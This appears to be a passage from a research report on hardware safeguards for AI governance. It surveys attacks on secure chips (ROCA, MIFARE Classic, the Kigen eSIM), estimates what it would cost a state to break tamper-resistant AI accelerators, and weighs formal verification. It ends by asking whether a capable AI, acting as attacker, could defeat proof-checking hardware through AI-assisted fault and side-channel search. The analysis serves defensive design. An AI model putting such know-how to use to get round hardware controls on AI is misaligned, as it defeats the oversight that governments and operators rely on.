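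A typical laptop can recognise the pattern in a public key in microseconds. An ordinary large prime can leave any of 48 remainders when divided by 210, but a power of 65537 can leave only 12. Infineon's primes are limited to the same 12 because 210 = 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 divides every *M* that Infineon used. The product of two such primes also leaves one of those 12 remainders, so the pattern shows in the public key. When the test uses the full *M* instead of 210, an unrelated 512-bit key would match by chance about once in 2¹⁵⁴ cases.

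To find the primes, the attacker guesses *a*. A correct guess gives the remainder of *p* after division by *M*, and a method devised by Don Coppersmith can calculate the rest of a prime from about half the information in it. For a 2,048-bit key there are about 2²⁵⁵ possible guesses, too many to try. But the remainder contains almost twice as much information as the method needs, so the researchers replaced *M* with a smaller number that divides it. That left about 21 billion guesses, each taking a fifth of a second.

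| Key length (bits) | Longest time on one processor core | Highest cost on rented computers |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 2 hours | $0.06 |
| 1,024 | 97 days | $76 |
| 2,048 | 141 years | $40,300 |
| 3,072 | 3 × 10²⁵ years | Out of reach |
| 4,096 | 1.3 billion years | $370 billion |

On average the attack takes half as long. An attacker can divide the guesses among many computers, and CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2017-023* (2017) calculates that 1,000 rented machines would need at most 17 days for a 2,048-bit key. The researchers first announced the flaw without the details of the attack, but Bernstein and Lange (2017), in *Reconstructing ROCA*, worked out the attack from that announcement. According to SecurityWeek, their version was 5–25% faster.

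ROCA needs only the public key, whereas EUCLEAK, the later attack on Infineon's signatures, requires physical access to each device. A sensor mesh or tamper response can't stop ROCA, because the attacker never touches the chip. The owner of a DNA synthesiser could read the proof checker's public key out of the synthesiser and calculate the signing key elsewhere.

The faulty library had been in use since at least 2012, in products certified under FIPS 140-2 and at Common Criteria level EAL5+. Nemec and colleagues found it in the TPMs of 10 of the 41 laptop models they tested. They warned that someone who factored a TPM's endorsement key could make the TPM appear to vouch for keys created outside it. They estimated that the flaw affected at least tens of millions of devices. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018)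 puts the figure at a billion chips or more.

### How Estonia responded

Estonia had about 800,000 affected identity cards, which people used to sign documents and log in to thousands of services. The researchers had told Infineon about the flaw in February 2017, but the Estonian authorities heard only on 30 August, from researchers rather than the company. According to EDRi's *Estonian eID article* (2017), the government said in its first statement, six days later, that the risk was not enough to cancel the cards.

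The Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017) reports that a software update was ready on 25 October and that the police suspended the certificates of 760,000 cards on 3 November. Owners could renew their cards from a home computer. The agency's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018) reports that they had renewed 494,000 by the end of March 2018, or 95% of the cards in electronic use. The government then revoked the certificates of almost 300,000 others. It knew of no case of anyone exploiting the flaw.

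The authority says the damage would have been much worse without several cryptographic libraries on the cards. *ROCA*, the public summary by Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017), likewise suggested switching affected devices to elliptic-curve keys, in which the researchers had found no weakness. Seven years later, EUCLEAK exposed a flaw in Infineon's elliptic-curve signatures. The switch was still an improvement, because EUCLEAK needs physical access, but the company's two algorithms were less independent than they had seemed.

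### MIFARE Classic

NXP tried to protect the MIFARE Classic, a contactless card for transport tickets and door locks, by keeping its cipher secret. But every card contained the same cipher, and NXP had sold more than a billion of them.

In *Reverse-Engineering a Cryptographic RFID Tag*, Nohl, Evans and colleagues photographed the tag's chip layer by layer through a standard optical microscope. The chip had several thousand logic gates but only about 70 types of gate. Once they had identified one gate of each type, software found the others. They then traced the wiring in the corner that held the cipher and encountered no tamper protection.

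The cipher was weak. Its keys were only 48 bits long, and an array of 64 programmable chips could try all of them in under 50 minutes. The card's "random" numbers depended only on how long it had been switched on, so an attacker could control them and then find a key in seconds using tables prepared beforehand. A strong cipher would have stayed secure after its design was discovered, as AES does even though its design is public.

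Improved versions were broken too. *Ciphertext-only Cryptanalysis on Hardened Mifare Classic Cards* (2015) describes recovering keys from several of them by radio within minutes. In 2020 the Chinese manufacturer Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics released a compatible card meant to resist all known attacks that need only the card. Teuwen's *MIFARE Classic* reports new attacks on it, and his employer, Quarkslab, says the work also uncovered a hardware backdoor. SecurityWeek reports that one key opened this backdoor on every card of that model.

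### The Kigen eSIM

An eSIM chip lets a phone download a mobile subscription instead of using a plastic SIM card. Each chip has a private key and a certificate, which mobile operators around the world accept as proof that the chip is genuine before sending it a subscription. In 2025 a Polish laboratory extracted one of these keys from a card made by Kigen. Security Explorations' *eSIM security* describes the attack, which took about eight months to develop.

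The laboratory exploited a flaw in the card's Kigen software, so it did not have to defeat the certified Infineon chip's defences against side channels and fault injection. The software did not properly check what type of data a program was handling, so a hostile program could read memory that belonged to other programs. Installing the hostile program required access to the card and knowledge of its installation keys.

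With the private key, the researchers no longer needed the card. A program on an ordinary computer could present the certificate and sign with the key, and the operators' servers accepted it as a tamper-resistant chip. The researchers used it to download unencrypted subscriptions they had bought from AT&T, Vodafone, China Mobile and others. They also put copies of one Orange subscription into two phones. When they switched on the second phone, it received the calls and text messages, and the first phone stopped receiving them. The servers apparently did not detect that a single chip was collecting subscriptions from operators in many countries.

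Kigen blames an industry test profile whose installation keys were public. Kigen (2025) says that most eSIM chips are not vulnerable and that its software now blocks such installations. Security Explorations replies that the profile only gave attackers access, and that the flaw was in Kigen's own code. Kigen has sent a patch to millions of eSIMs, but a patch cannot recover a key that somebody has already copied, and the stolen key's certificate was valid for 100 years.

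Attestation has the same weakness. With keys like those that researchers took from Intel and AMD processors, an operator with no protected servers could report having a thousand. The customer might become suspicious if the same chip identity appeared a thousand times. But TEE.fail extracted a key that certifies other attestation keys, and an attacker with such a key could give each imaginary server its own identity.

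The danger grows with the number of trusted devices. Suppose synthesisers everywhere accepted approvals from any of 10,000 proof checkers, and each checker had a 0.1% chance of losing its key. The chance that all the checkers kept their keys would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.005%.

### Unique keys

If every device has its own key, extracting one key does not reveal the others, provided that the keys are independent, which HDCP's were not. Separate keys also limit the damage from a stolen key if each synthesiser accepts only the checker paired with it. But with pairing, someone has to authorise a replacement when a checker fails, and whoever controls that process can approve a false checker for any synthesiser.

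Software updates can reintroduce a secret shared across devices. Security Explorations reported a second flaw in Kigen's cards that involved secret keys stored in the firmware and let an attacker overwrite that firmware. Designers can avoid this mistake by signing updates with a private key that stays with the manufacturer and storing only the public key on each device.

Unique keys do not prevent a class break that comes from a design flaw, because the same method works on every key. The keys in Estonia's cards were all different, but ROCA applied to all of them. The attacker must repeat the calculation for each key, so factoring the keys of 800,000 cards at an average of $20,000 each would have cost $16 billion. But someone who wanted to forge one person's signature would have paid only about $20,000, and a proof checker's owner might also need only one key.

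### Revocation and short-lived certificates

Revoking a key means telling everyone to stop trusting it. Somebody must first discover the theft, and copying a key may leave no trace. Estonia had an unusual advantage because the flaw was visible in the public keys, so it could identify every vulnerable card without knowing whether anyone had attacked any of them.

The warning also has to reach every device that relies on the key. The owner of a synthesiser could disconnect it from the network, so the synthesiser would have to stop working whenever its list of revoked keys was out of date. Honest users need replacements too. Security Explorations does not know whether Kigen revoked any certificates, and points out that revoking them for all the vulnerable cards would mean issuing millions of new certificates and installing each on its card. A government or company facing that much disruption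 may delay revocation, as Estonia did for nine weeks.

Short-lived certificates limit the damage from a stolen key even if nobody notices the theft. If a proof checker's certificate expired every week, a stolen key would normally be useful for a week at most. The synthesiser would need a clock that its owner could not turn back, and the checker would need regular contact with the authority that issues certificates. That authority would also have to distinguish the real checker from a thief. If the checker proves its identity with the same key the thief copied, the thief can renew the certificate too. An inspector could visit before each renewal, but weekly visits to thousands of devices would be expensive.

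### Diverse designs

The main remedy for a shared flaw is to use chips of different designs. If an attacker had an independent 10% chance of breaking each of two designs, a synthesiser that required signatures from both would reduce the chance of success to 1%, while one that accepted either would raise it to 19%.

Devices from different brands may share a design. Infineon's faulty library was in TPMs in Lenovo, HP, Toshiba and Fujitsu computers, and apparently in the YubiKey 4. The designers of a proof-checking system would have to find out who made each chip and who wrote its cryptographic software. Ideally, they would also find out who evaluated the chip, because a single laboratory carried out all the evaluations that missed the EUCLEAK flaw.

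Nemec and colleagues suggest going further by having several independent implementations generate and use a key together, so that no single faulty one can weaken it. They acknowledge that such methods often require changing existing systems and that some are too slow for small chips. Requiring separate signatures is simpler, and a basic proof checker is short enough that several teams could each write one at modest cost, although a mistake in the rule would still affect every checker.

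## What does it cost to break a chip, and what could a state afford?

The damage from a class break depends on how easily an attacker can repeat the attack. Evaluators who certify smart cards under the Common Criteria therefore score two stages of an attack separately. Identification is the one-time work of finding an attack, showing that it succeeds, and writing a script that someone else could follow. Exploitation means following that script on another device.

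### How evaluators score an attack

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, publishes the scoring rules for European certificates. Under the draft of version 2, *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), evaluators give points for six factors and add up the points from both stages. ENISA's web page *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024), which the agency keeps up to date, lists the final version, dated 16 December 2025, as the one that applies.

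The last column below is a rough score for the laser attack on the Tangem card. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attack took long preparation and then about two hours per card.

| Factor | Identification | Exploitation | What earns the most points | Tangem attack (both stages) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0–6 | 0–10 | More than four months | 5 + 3 |
| Expertise | 0–7 | 0–6 | Experts in several fields | 5 + 2 to 4 |
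| Knowledge of the product | 0–9 | 0–5 | Design secrets that only a few people know | 0 |
| Access to samples | 0–3 | 0–6 | More than 100 samples | 0 to 3 |
| Equipment | 0–7 | 0–8 | Several kinds of bespoke equipment | 3 + 4 |
| Special test samples | 0–9 | None | Samples that never leave the maker | 0 |

The Tangem attack scores between 22 and 27 points, assuming the preparation took more than a month. The score is a range because it is unclear how many cards the researchers used up and how skilled someone would have to be to repeat the attack. A product gets the highest rating, "high", only if the easiest attack the evaluators find scores at least 31. If evaluators had tested the finished card and found this attack, the card would probably have missed that rating.

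A product rates poorly under these rules if all its devices share a secret. If identification reveals a master key common to every device, the script can include the key, so exploitation adds no points. An attacker with only public information and ordinary samples can then score at most 6 + 7 + 3 + 7 = 23 points, well short of 31.

The score is a much weaker guide to what a state could do. A chip that would take a state laboratory five months and one that would take it ten years can get the same points for time. Equipment points also stop rising once an attack needs several kinds of tool that each cost more than €200,000. ENISA expects testing a new chip to take about three person-months, whereas Roche worked on EUCLEAK for about two years, with long pauses. But evaluators start with an advantage, because makers can give them confidential documents and special samples.

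Evaluators can also dismiss an attack as impractical if it takes too long to be useful. ENISA gives the example of a card whose keys the issuer cancels within days of its loss, which makes a week-long attack useless. If the card held keys for a whole system, even a year-long attack might be worthwhile. A proof checker is closer to the second case, so its designers should not rely on a rating that assumes the attacker has a deadline.

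### What the published attacks cost

The table brings together attacks from all the kinds of device covered so far. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Device | Year | Method | Equipment | First-time effort | Each further device | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas DS5002FP processor | 1990s | Guessed instructions | About $300, plus a PC | Under 3 months | Minutes | Kuhn |
| IBM 4758, bank software | 2001 | Permitted commands | $995 | — | 20 minutes, plus 2 days of computing | Clayton and Bond |
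| IBM 4758, enclosure | 2000–2005 | Physical attack | — | No attack found | — | Anderson |
| Infineon SLE66 chip | 2010 | Microprobing | Rented at $350 an hour | 6–9 months | 6–7 hours | Tarnovsky |
| Trezor One and Model T wallets | 2020 | Voltage dips | Several hundred dollars | — | 15 minutes | Kraken |
| Google Titan key | 2021 | Side channel | About $12,000 | Over 4 months | Up to 10 hours, plus analysis | Lomné and Roche |
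| AMD server processors | 2021 | Voltage dip | About $42 | — | Under 5 hours | Buhren and Krachenfels |
| AMD firmware TPM | 2023 | Voltage dip | About $195 | — | 2–3 hours | Jacob and colleagues |
| DS28C36 secure element | 2023 | Two laser pulses | — | Several weeks or more | Under a day | Abdellatif and Hériveaux |
| YubiKey 5 | 2024 | Side channel | About €10,000 | About 2 years, with pauses | Under an hour, plus a day of analysis | Roche |
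| Separate TPMs | 2025 | Reset | At most $5 | — | Under 10 minutes | *Not Discrete Enough* |
| RP2350 memory | 2025 | Ion-beam imaging | Rented at about $200 an hour | 1–2 weeks | 1–2 days | Zonenberg and colleagues |
| Intel and AMD server TEEs | 2025 | Interposer, reading | Under $1,000 | — | None for forged Intel reports | Chuang and colleagues |
| Intel TDX | 2026 | Interposer, dropping writes | $159 in parts | — | Minutes to install | De Meulemeester and colleagues |
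| Xbox One | 2026 | Two voltage dips | Cheap microcontroller and switch | About 2 years | 1–30 minutes | Semiconductor Engineering |
| Tangem card | 2026 | One laser pulse | About $250,000 | Long, but no figure | About 2 hours | Ledger Donjon |

Repeating an attack usually takes far less work than inventing it. Tarnovsky needed at least six months to develop an attack and seven hours to repeat it. Gaasedelen needed two years to develop one and half an hour or less to repeat it.

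Equipment costs depend more on the target's physical protection than on the year. Every attack in the table that cost less than $1,000 used an exposed connection, a power line or a command the device was built to accept. Attacks on the secure elements themselves needed equipment worth about $10,000 to $250,000, or rented time on machines that cost more. Nobody in Anderson's group got through the IBM enclosure.

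But the tools are getting better and cheaper. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes falling prices for electron microscopes and ion-beam machines, and machine-learning methods that defeat established defences against side-channel attacks. Chip makers need much of the same equipment to find faults in their own products, so governments could not easily keep it from attackers. The smaller chip features that hinder attackers also make it harder for a defender to find a backdoor.

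Equipment prices understate the cost of an attack because they leave out expertise. If Lomné and Roche had each spent four months on the Titan key at a salary of $200,000 a year, their time would have cost about $133,000, or 11 times as much as their equipment. Ruined samples add to the cost. Tangem's *Laser Fault Injection (LFI) Attacks Against Secure Elements* points out that Ledger Donjon destroyed many chips while working out its attacks on one family of secure elements. Tangem has an interest in making such attacks look difficult, but the losses matter to an attacker with only one target chip.

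The record also leaves out most failed attempts and everything that states keep secret. The published attack times may be longer than necessary, because researchers seldom speed up an attack once they have shown that it works. A state that repeated the same attack thousands of times would probably get faster at it.

### From one device to 100,000

Let *F* be the identification cost, which the attacker pays once, and *v* the exploitation cost for each device. The average cost of breaking *n* devices is

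*F*/*n* + *v*

An attacker who needs one signing key pays the fixed cost *F* plus the per-device cost *v*, and *F* is nearly all of the total. An attacker who wants to remove the restrictions from a whole data centre can spread *F* over many devices, so *v* matters much more.

Suppose a state has seized 100,000 AI accelerators, the specialised processors that train and run AI models, each in a tamper-resistant package that enforces some rule. Nobody has published a figure for breaking such a package, but if each device took two hours, as in the Tangem attack, the work would take 200,000 bench-hours, or about 100 person-years at 2,000 hours a year. Fifty benches running around the clock, staffed by about 220 technicians in shifts, would finish in 167 days.

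The benches would cost $12.5 million at $250,000 each, and the labour would cost $20 million at $100 an hour, which makes *v* about $325. If *F* were $10 million, which is only a guess, the operation would cost $42.5 million, or $425 per accelerator. According to O'Gara and colleagues, the largest data centres then under construction had hundreds of thousands of accelerators each and cost billions of dollars. The attack would therefore add perhaps 1% or 2% to the price of the hardware.

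Time might be a bigger obstacle than money, but the state could start using freed accelerators before it had finished the rest. Fifty benches would free 600 accelerators a day, or 10,000 in about 17 days. For an extra $112.5 million, the state could have 500 benches and free all 100,000 in about 17 days. It could also do the identification work in secret beforehand on accelerators it had bought.

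These results depend heavily on the two-hour assumption. A Tangem card is a small chip in thin plastic, with no battery or active enclosure. The upper estimate for reading the RP2350's memory on an additional chip is two working days. If each accelerator took that long, the job would need 800 person-years. Fifty benches would take more than three and a half years. O'Gara and colleagues assume that an accelerator is useful for about three years, so most of the effort would be wasted.

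In a class break, *v* is close to zero. If a firmware flaw let the state turn off the rule on every accelerator with one program, breaking 100,000 devices would cost little more than the $10 million spent finding the flaw, and the work would take as long as installing the program. Money spent on tougher packages would not prevent this attack.

Designers can raise *F* by using several designs. With five unrelated designs, the state would have to pay *F* five times, which adds $40 million in this example. It would also have to start again with each new generation of accelerators if the makers had fixed the old weaknesses. Making the state repeat its work helps most when identification takes years, as it did with the YubiKey, and least if a capable AI system can shorten that step.

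### What AI governance researchers propose

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assesses 20 hardware-level ways to monitor or restrict AI computing and sorts attackers into three tiers:

- Commercial companies that want to avoid licence costs or reporting rules. They would mostly attack the software, for example by altering firmware or disguising what they were running.
- Well-funded groups outside government. They could also use side channels and voltage faults, but only on selected devices.
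- States with laboratories for semiconductor failure analysis. They could edit circuits with ion beams, probe them with needles and reverse-engineer whole chips.

Ansari argues that physical attacks do not scale even for a state, because editing or probing thousands of chips one at a time would be "economically implausible". Whether this is true depends on *v*. A state could easily afford $325 per device, but if each device took several days, Ansari would probably be right.

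One design that Ansari reviews would raise *v* directly. James Petrie, who researches hardware controls for AI, has proposed scattering thousands of small security blocks across an accelerator. Each block would disable part of the chip unless it received a valid licence. If a chip had 10,000 blocks and an attacker needed one minute for each, breaking the chip would take about a week. But Ansari doubts that blocks of about 40,000 transistors have room for good defences against side-channel and fault attacks. A flaw in how the blocks check licences would also affect all of them.

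Ansari considers supply-chain sabotage a more serious threat from states, since a backdoor added during design or manufacture would be a class break prepared in advance, affecting a whole production run. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Onni Aarne raise the related problem that a state a treaty is meant to bind may help design the hardware, and could steer the design towards an enclosure vulnerable to one type of laser attack.

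Petrie and Aarne propose a system that is close to a proof checker. An auditable "guarantee processor" monitors an accelerator and can stop it from breaking agreed rules, and a secure enclosure protects the hardware from tampering. They consider tamper-evident enclosures, tamper-responsive ones that disable the accelerator, and ones that derive a key from their own physical properties, as the electrode foil does.

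The enclosure could surround one chip, a circuit board, a rack or an entire data centre. Larger enclosures are quicker to design, because they do not have to fit a particular accelerator, but an attacker who gets through one reaches everything inside. Larger enclosures also make repairs difficult. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 accelerators, the run stopped 466 times in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused most of the unexpected stops. A sealed rack would therefore need spare accelerators inside. The enclosure must also let heat out. A single chip can give off 1,200 watts, and the air or liquid that cools it has to pass through the barrier or transfer the heat across it.

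Petrie and Aarne find that, judging by the public literature, the best enclosures are very hard to get through, but they think states can probably do it. They say it is difficult to estimate what each further device would cost a state, so *v* is unknown for the attacker who matters most.

Their time estimates are mostly for the easier kind of enclosure. Adapting existing tamper-evidence methods to data centres would take two to ten person-years, and the result could be in use within one to three years. They expect a complete system to take two to four years if it fits existing hardware easily. If makers had to build it into new accelerators, those accelerators would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace the old ones in advanced AI development. They suggest treating an enclosure that could stop an openly hostile state as a separate project, and note that governments with classified knowledge may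 be better able to judge whether it is feasible.

Their target was large-scale deployment by 2027. In April 2026 Ansari still placed this approach among those that need further research and development.

### An opened device must be useless

David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher known as davidad, sets a stricter requirement. He accepts that an owner can always crush a machine or slice it open, but argues that after such an attack "it should fail bricked", with no usable processor and no readable data. In *flexHEG*, a recorded talk, he proposes a perimeter with sensors for heat, movement and electrical disturbance, which would also emit noise to hide signals from inside. If the device detected an intrusion, it would blow fuses buried among the structures that generate its memory keys.

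He thinks this is possible because any volume has a surface that designers can guard, and signals weaken with distance. But he is less confident about physical security than about software, where he expects formal verification to let the defender win outright. He says some of the problems he divides the design into are not completely solved. The argument about surfaces also assumes that designers can list every way through the surface, which the history of side channels gives reason to doubt.

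Permanent disablement would raise the cost of an attack more than a stronger case would. If an accelerator is worth $30,000 and the attacker ruins half of those he tries to open, each success costs an extra $30,000, almost a hundred times the $325 for labour and benches. If he ruins nine in ten, each success costs an extra $270,000, and a state that seized 100,000 accelerators would end up with 10,000 working ones.

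However, the owner pays for false alarms. If 1% of the devices destroyed themselves by mistake each year, a centre with 100,000 accelerators would lose about three a day, worth $30 million a year.

The requirement also works only if the valuable hardware is inside the enclosure, as with an accelerator, which cannot train a model once it is ruined. If a proof checker sits beside a DNA synthesiser, ruining the checker leaves the synthesiser intact, and the owner could try to alter the synthesiser to run without a signature.

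### Secret cheating and open seizure

How much protection a device needs depends on whether its owner minds getting caught tampering with it. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish attackers who spend little and badly want to avoid discovery, those who spend a lot but still want to stay hidden, and those who do not care about being discovered. Petrie and Aarne call the last two groups covert and overt adversaries, respectively.

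Against a covert adversary, tamper evidence may be enough. Ansari compares it to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors aim to detect the diversion of nuclear material and cannot physically prevent it. Suppose a state has secretly altered 1,000 of its 100,000 accelerators, and inspectors examine 300 at random. The chance that they find at least one altered device is

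1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The state would have to open many devices to gain much computing power, and the more it opens, the more likely it is to be caught. Inspection limits *n*, the number of devices the state can open, but does not make each attack more expensive.

This reasoning fails if the attacker needs only a few devices. With 10 altered accelerators, the same inspection would have only about a 3% chance of finding one. An attacker who wants to copy a signing key that many machines accept needs just one device, so inspectors would have to examine every proof checker that holds such a key. The owner might also report the opened device as lost.

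The evidence also has to be reliable. Petrie and Aarne mention reports that attackers could defeat some Cold War seals, and the researchers who opened Entrust's nShield appliance in 2025 left no sign that they had done so. Seals are more convincing when combined with cameras, unannounced visits and protection for whistleblowers. Dozens of employees were involved in the Volkswagen emissions scandal, which Petrie and Aarne cite as an example of covert cheating by a company. A large operation to open accelerators would also need many people to keep quiet.

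None of this stops a government that expels the inspectors and takes the data centre. Other countries would already know about the seizure, so a broken seal would give them no new information. They could respond with sanctions or force, but the hardware would have to keep the accelerators from running forbidden work.

Expiring licences would help a little. Petrie and Aarne describe accelerators that stop working unless their licences are renewed regularly, for example every three months. After a seizure, other countries could refuse to renew them. But 50 benches, each taking two hours per device, would free 54,000 accelerators in 90 days. Weekly licences would reduce that to 4,200, though honest operators would have to renew far more often. A class break would make either interval irrelevant.

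## Could a highly capable AI defeat proof-checking hardware?

An attacker who needs only one signing key spends most of their money working out the attack. Much of that work is reading, calculation and trial and error, which AI systems do increasingly well, so a capable AI could speed up a state's laboratory. The AI might also be the attacker, in which case it would have no laboratory and could only send requests to the proof checker and talk to people.

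Researchers disagree about whether hardware could withstand such opponents, mainly because they disagree about what a proof can cover.

### The argument from impossibility

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that intelligence does not help with an impossible task, such as proving a false theorem or building a perpetual-motion machine. If designers could prove that a device never approves an action that breaks its rule, they would not need to predict what the AI might try.

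They also argue that only a proof is enough. A computer has a finite number of states, so if a safety property holds in every state the machine can reach, a proof of it exists. Otherwise, some sequence of events violates the property, and a sufficiently capable AI may find it. Testing cannot rule out such a sequence, because even 300 bits of memory have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark concludes that building human-level AI without provable, or at least quantitative, safety bounds should be illegal, just as selling a drug without them is.

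The argument works for a mathematical model of a computer, but it overstates what an attacker can do with a violation. Anyone could in principle guess a 256-bit signing key on the first try, so forging a signature is never strictly impossible. Designers need to show that forgery takes an infeasible amount of work. Nobody has proved this for the signature schemes in common use.

### Dickson's objection

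Andrew Dickson replies in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, and that engineers have never had one about a machine's behaviour in the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that its landing software was free of certain internal bugs. They had no proof that the rover would land, or even that a defective transistor would not stop the software. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about 20% of the risk. Eliminating the software risk would therefore lower a 50% failure rate only to about 40%.

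He makes a similar point about the rule. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require a model of what it does inside a human body. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. According to *Formal Verification is Overrated*, another critical talk, the task would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

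One commenter on Dickson's essay objected that Dickson was arguing against a stronger proposal than supporters had made. Their suggestions included a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. A device can check a sequence against a list of pathogens without simulating a human body, although the list may be incomplete.

Dickson's hardest objection for a proof checker is that even with a correct proof about a synthesiser's design, a buyer still has to check that the actual machine matches that design, with no hidden backdoor or manufacturing defect. Dickson thinks this would take "intensive, continuous physical inspections", which might themselves create security risks.

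Tegmark and Omohundro recognise the problem and cite a backdoor that researchers built from a single hidden capacitor. The capacitor charges a little whenever the chip runs a rare instruction, and eventually gives the attacker control. They suggest protected manufacturing, records of where each chip has been, and designs that are easier to inspect. But these are research goals, and inspection is particularly hard on chips with the smallest features.

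### Omohundro's replies

Omohundro accepted most of Dickson's specific points but drew a different conclusion. He argued that the laws of physics are completely known for everyday conditions, at energies below about 10¹¹ electronvolts, while chemical bonds involve less than 10 electronvolts. An attacker would therefore find it extremely hard to exploit unknown physics, and designers could calculate the energy such an attack would take.

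Other participants doubted that this helps much. Nobody derives the behaviour of a real chip from particle physics. Engineers use approximations that each suit one kind of problem, often fitted to measurements, and build in margins for what the approximations omit.

Omohundro also pointed out that a proof does not require a full simulation. His example was a weight on a spring. If the weight has mass *m* and the spring has stiffness *c*, the position *x* obeys

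*m* · d²*x*/d*t*² = −*cx*

The total energy *E* = ½*mv*² + ½*cx*², where *v* is the speed, never changes. The spring's share, ½*cx*², cannot exceed the total, so we know without calculating the weight's path that it can never move further from the centre than √(2*E*/*c*).

The example also shows that a proof about an attacked device would need an assumption about how strong the attack can be. If someone pushes the weight, the original limit no longer applies. If the push can add at most an energy *A*, the limit becomes √(2(*E* + *A*)/*c*), however cleverly the attacker times the push. But the proof does not establish that *A* is the most the attacker can add, or that the spring will not break.

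Omohundro's remaining reply was that designers can choose designs that are easy to verify, so they don't have to verify arbitrary machines. That is a good answer for a proof checker, which can be small and do only one job. It is less convincing for the thousands of existing machines the checker might control, and Omohundro expected a difficult transition in which older systems remained vulnerable.

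### What a proof could cover

Applied to the four ways a proof-checking device can fail, the dispute looks like this:

| Failure | What a proof might show | What it would assume |
|---|---|---|
| Someone copies the key | An attacker with limited measurements learns nothing useful | The limit on those measurements |
| The device skips the check | No combination of up to a stated number of faults produces an approval | The number of faults and what each can do |
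| Someone alters the input | The device signs only the request it checked | The chip matches its design and runs undisturbed |
| The rule is wrong | The request meets the written rule | Meeting the rule makes the request harmless |

Dickson is right that no such proof makes an attack on a physical device impossible. Tegmark and Omohundro nearly concede this when they say the proof-checking hardware would ideally be "provably safe against specified levels of attack".

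This weaker guarantee would still be useful against an AI, because greater intelligence doesn't help an attacker who stays within the specified limits. The AI would have to exceed those limits, for example with better instruments, or find a physical effect missing from the model. Both can happen, as we know from masking, where circuits proved secure on paper leaked through glitches or had too little noise.

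### Finding faults with fewer attempts

The best measurements of how much machine learning helps an attacker come from fault injection. To disturb a chip with a voltage dip, an attacker has to choose when the dip starts, how deep it is and how long it lasts. With 100 possible values for each, there are a million combinations, and perhaps only a few work.

*GlitchLab* (Hossain, Mahadevan and colleagues, September 2026) describes two programs that learn from each attempt, neither of which uses a language model. Exhaustive and random searches ignore earlier results, and a method that records only success or failure learns little before its first success. *GlitchLab* distinguishes five results, including normal operation, a crash and a fault of the wrong kind. A crash suggests that the disturbance was too strong, while normal operation suggests that it was too weak or came at the wrong time.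 One program directs its attempts towards promising regions, and the other uses a large set of decision trees to predict the result of each setting.

The team tested the two new search programs on three boards of the same model, each running an encryption program, a password check and a simple loop. On the encryption program and the loop, the new search programs found a useful fault with 2 to 85 times fewer attempts than established search methods, and 26 to 1,237 times faster. On the password check, both found a useful fault, while the established methods found none within 5,000 attempts. After the first success, the decision-tree search program reproduced the fault 7.3 to 21 times as often as the other new program.

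Reducing the number of attempts could matter even more than saving time if the chip counts disturbances. The Samsung chip in Tangem's wallet card stopped working after about 256 disturbances. If a search took 10,000 attempts, an attacker who could not get around the counter would use up 40 cards. Cutting the attempts by a factor of 85 would leave about 118, which one card might survive.

But nobody has shown that the improvement carries over to such a chip. The tests used Riscure Pinata boards, which are made for practising these attacks. Hossain and colleagues also assumed that someone had already found a way to apply the voltage dips, and they excluded lasers, microprobing and anything else that requires opening the chip. They work for Keysight, which sells GlitchLab, so an independent test on a well-protected chip would be useful.

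Two of the same researchers, van Woudenberg and Velegalati, have also used language models to run the search. Their course, *Glitching Edge AI*, covers agents that adjust voltage faults overnight on a commercial image-recognition processor. The faults make the system miss objects or detect objects that are not there. The course description gives no success rates.

### Reading signals and designs

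Language models can now do some side-channel analysis too. In the May 2026 preprint *Autonomous LLM-Orchestrated Side-Channel Extraction Against Fully Unrolled and Masked Architectures*, Gurram, Idowu and colleagues had a language-model agent analyse an AES circuit on an FPGA. The circuit performed all the rounds of the cipher in one large block of logic, so activity from the other bytes obscured the signal from any one byte.

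Standard correlation analysis reached a correlation of only about 0.11, which the team considered indistinguishable from chance. The agent then switched to a method that subtracts a baseline recording, and the peak correlation rose above 0.318 for all 16 bytes. As a rule of thumb, an attack needs about 28/ρ² traces, so a true correlation of 0.318 would require roughly 280. The team presents the new method as a way around the circuit's noise, but the result is weaker evidence than recovering an unknown key, because the agent compared its measurements with values it already knew.

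*SCA-GPT* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent for evaluators that takes one instruction in ordinary language and tests a device's recorded signals for leaks according to an international standard. The researchers tried it with three language models on 13 sets of measurements from smart cards, microcontrollers and FPGAs. It completed between 87.7% and 94.6% of the assessments, in an average of 253 seconds. An agent without its specialised tools and knowledge base completed none.

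That gap suggests these models still depended heavily on human expertise, which the team had collected from 155 documents. But once someone has assembled the tools, anyone with a copy can use that expertise. Completing a standard assessment is also easier than inventing an attack like EUCLEAK, which required Roche to notice something evaluators had missed for 14 years.

AI also helps with reverse engineering. The security company Bishop Fox asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to work out how a SonicWall network appliance encrypted its firmware. Claude traced the decryption through the compiled program, found that the appliance contained everything needed to rebuild the key, and decrypted the firmware. A senior Bishop Fox researcher had previously done the same work by hand.

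Secrecy becomes a weaker defence if AI makes reverse engineering easy. A state would reverse-engineer a secret design anyway, so the secrecy would mostly keep out friendly reviewers who are unwilling to break a licence agreement.

None of these teams reports breaking a certified secure element. Their results show that AI can speed up several stages of an attack, but they don't show that it can complete an attack on the best chips.

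### What still needs a laboratory

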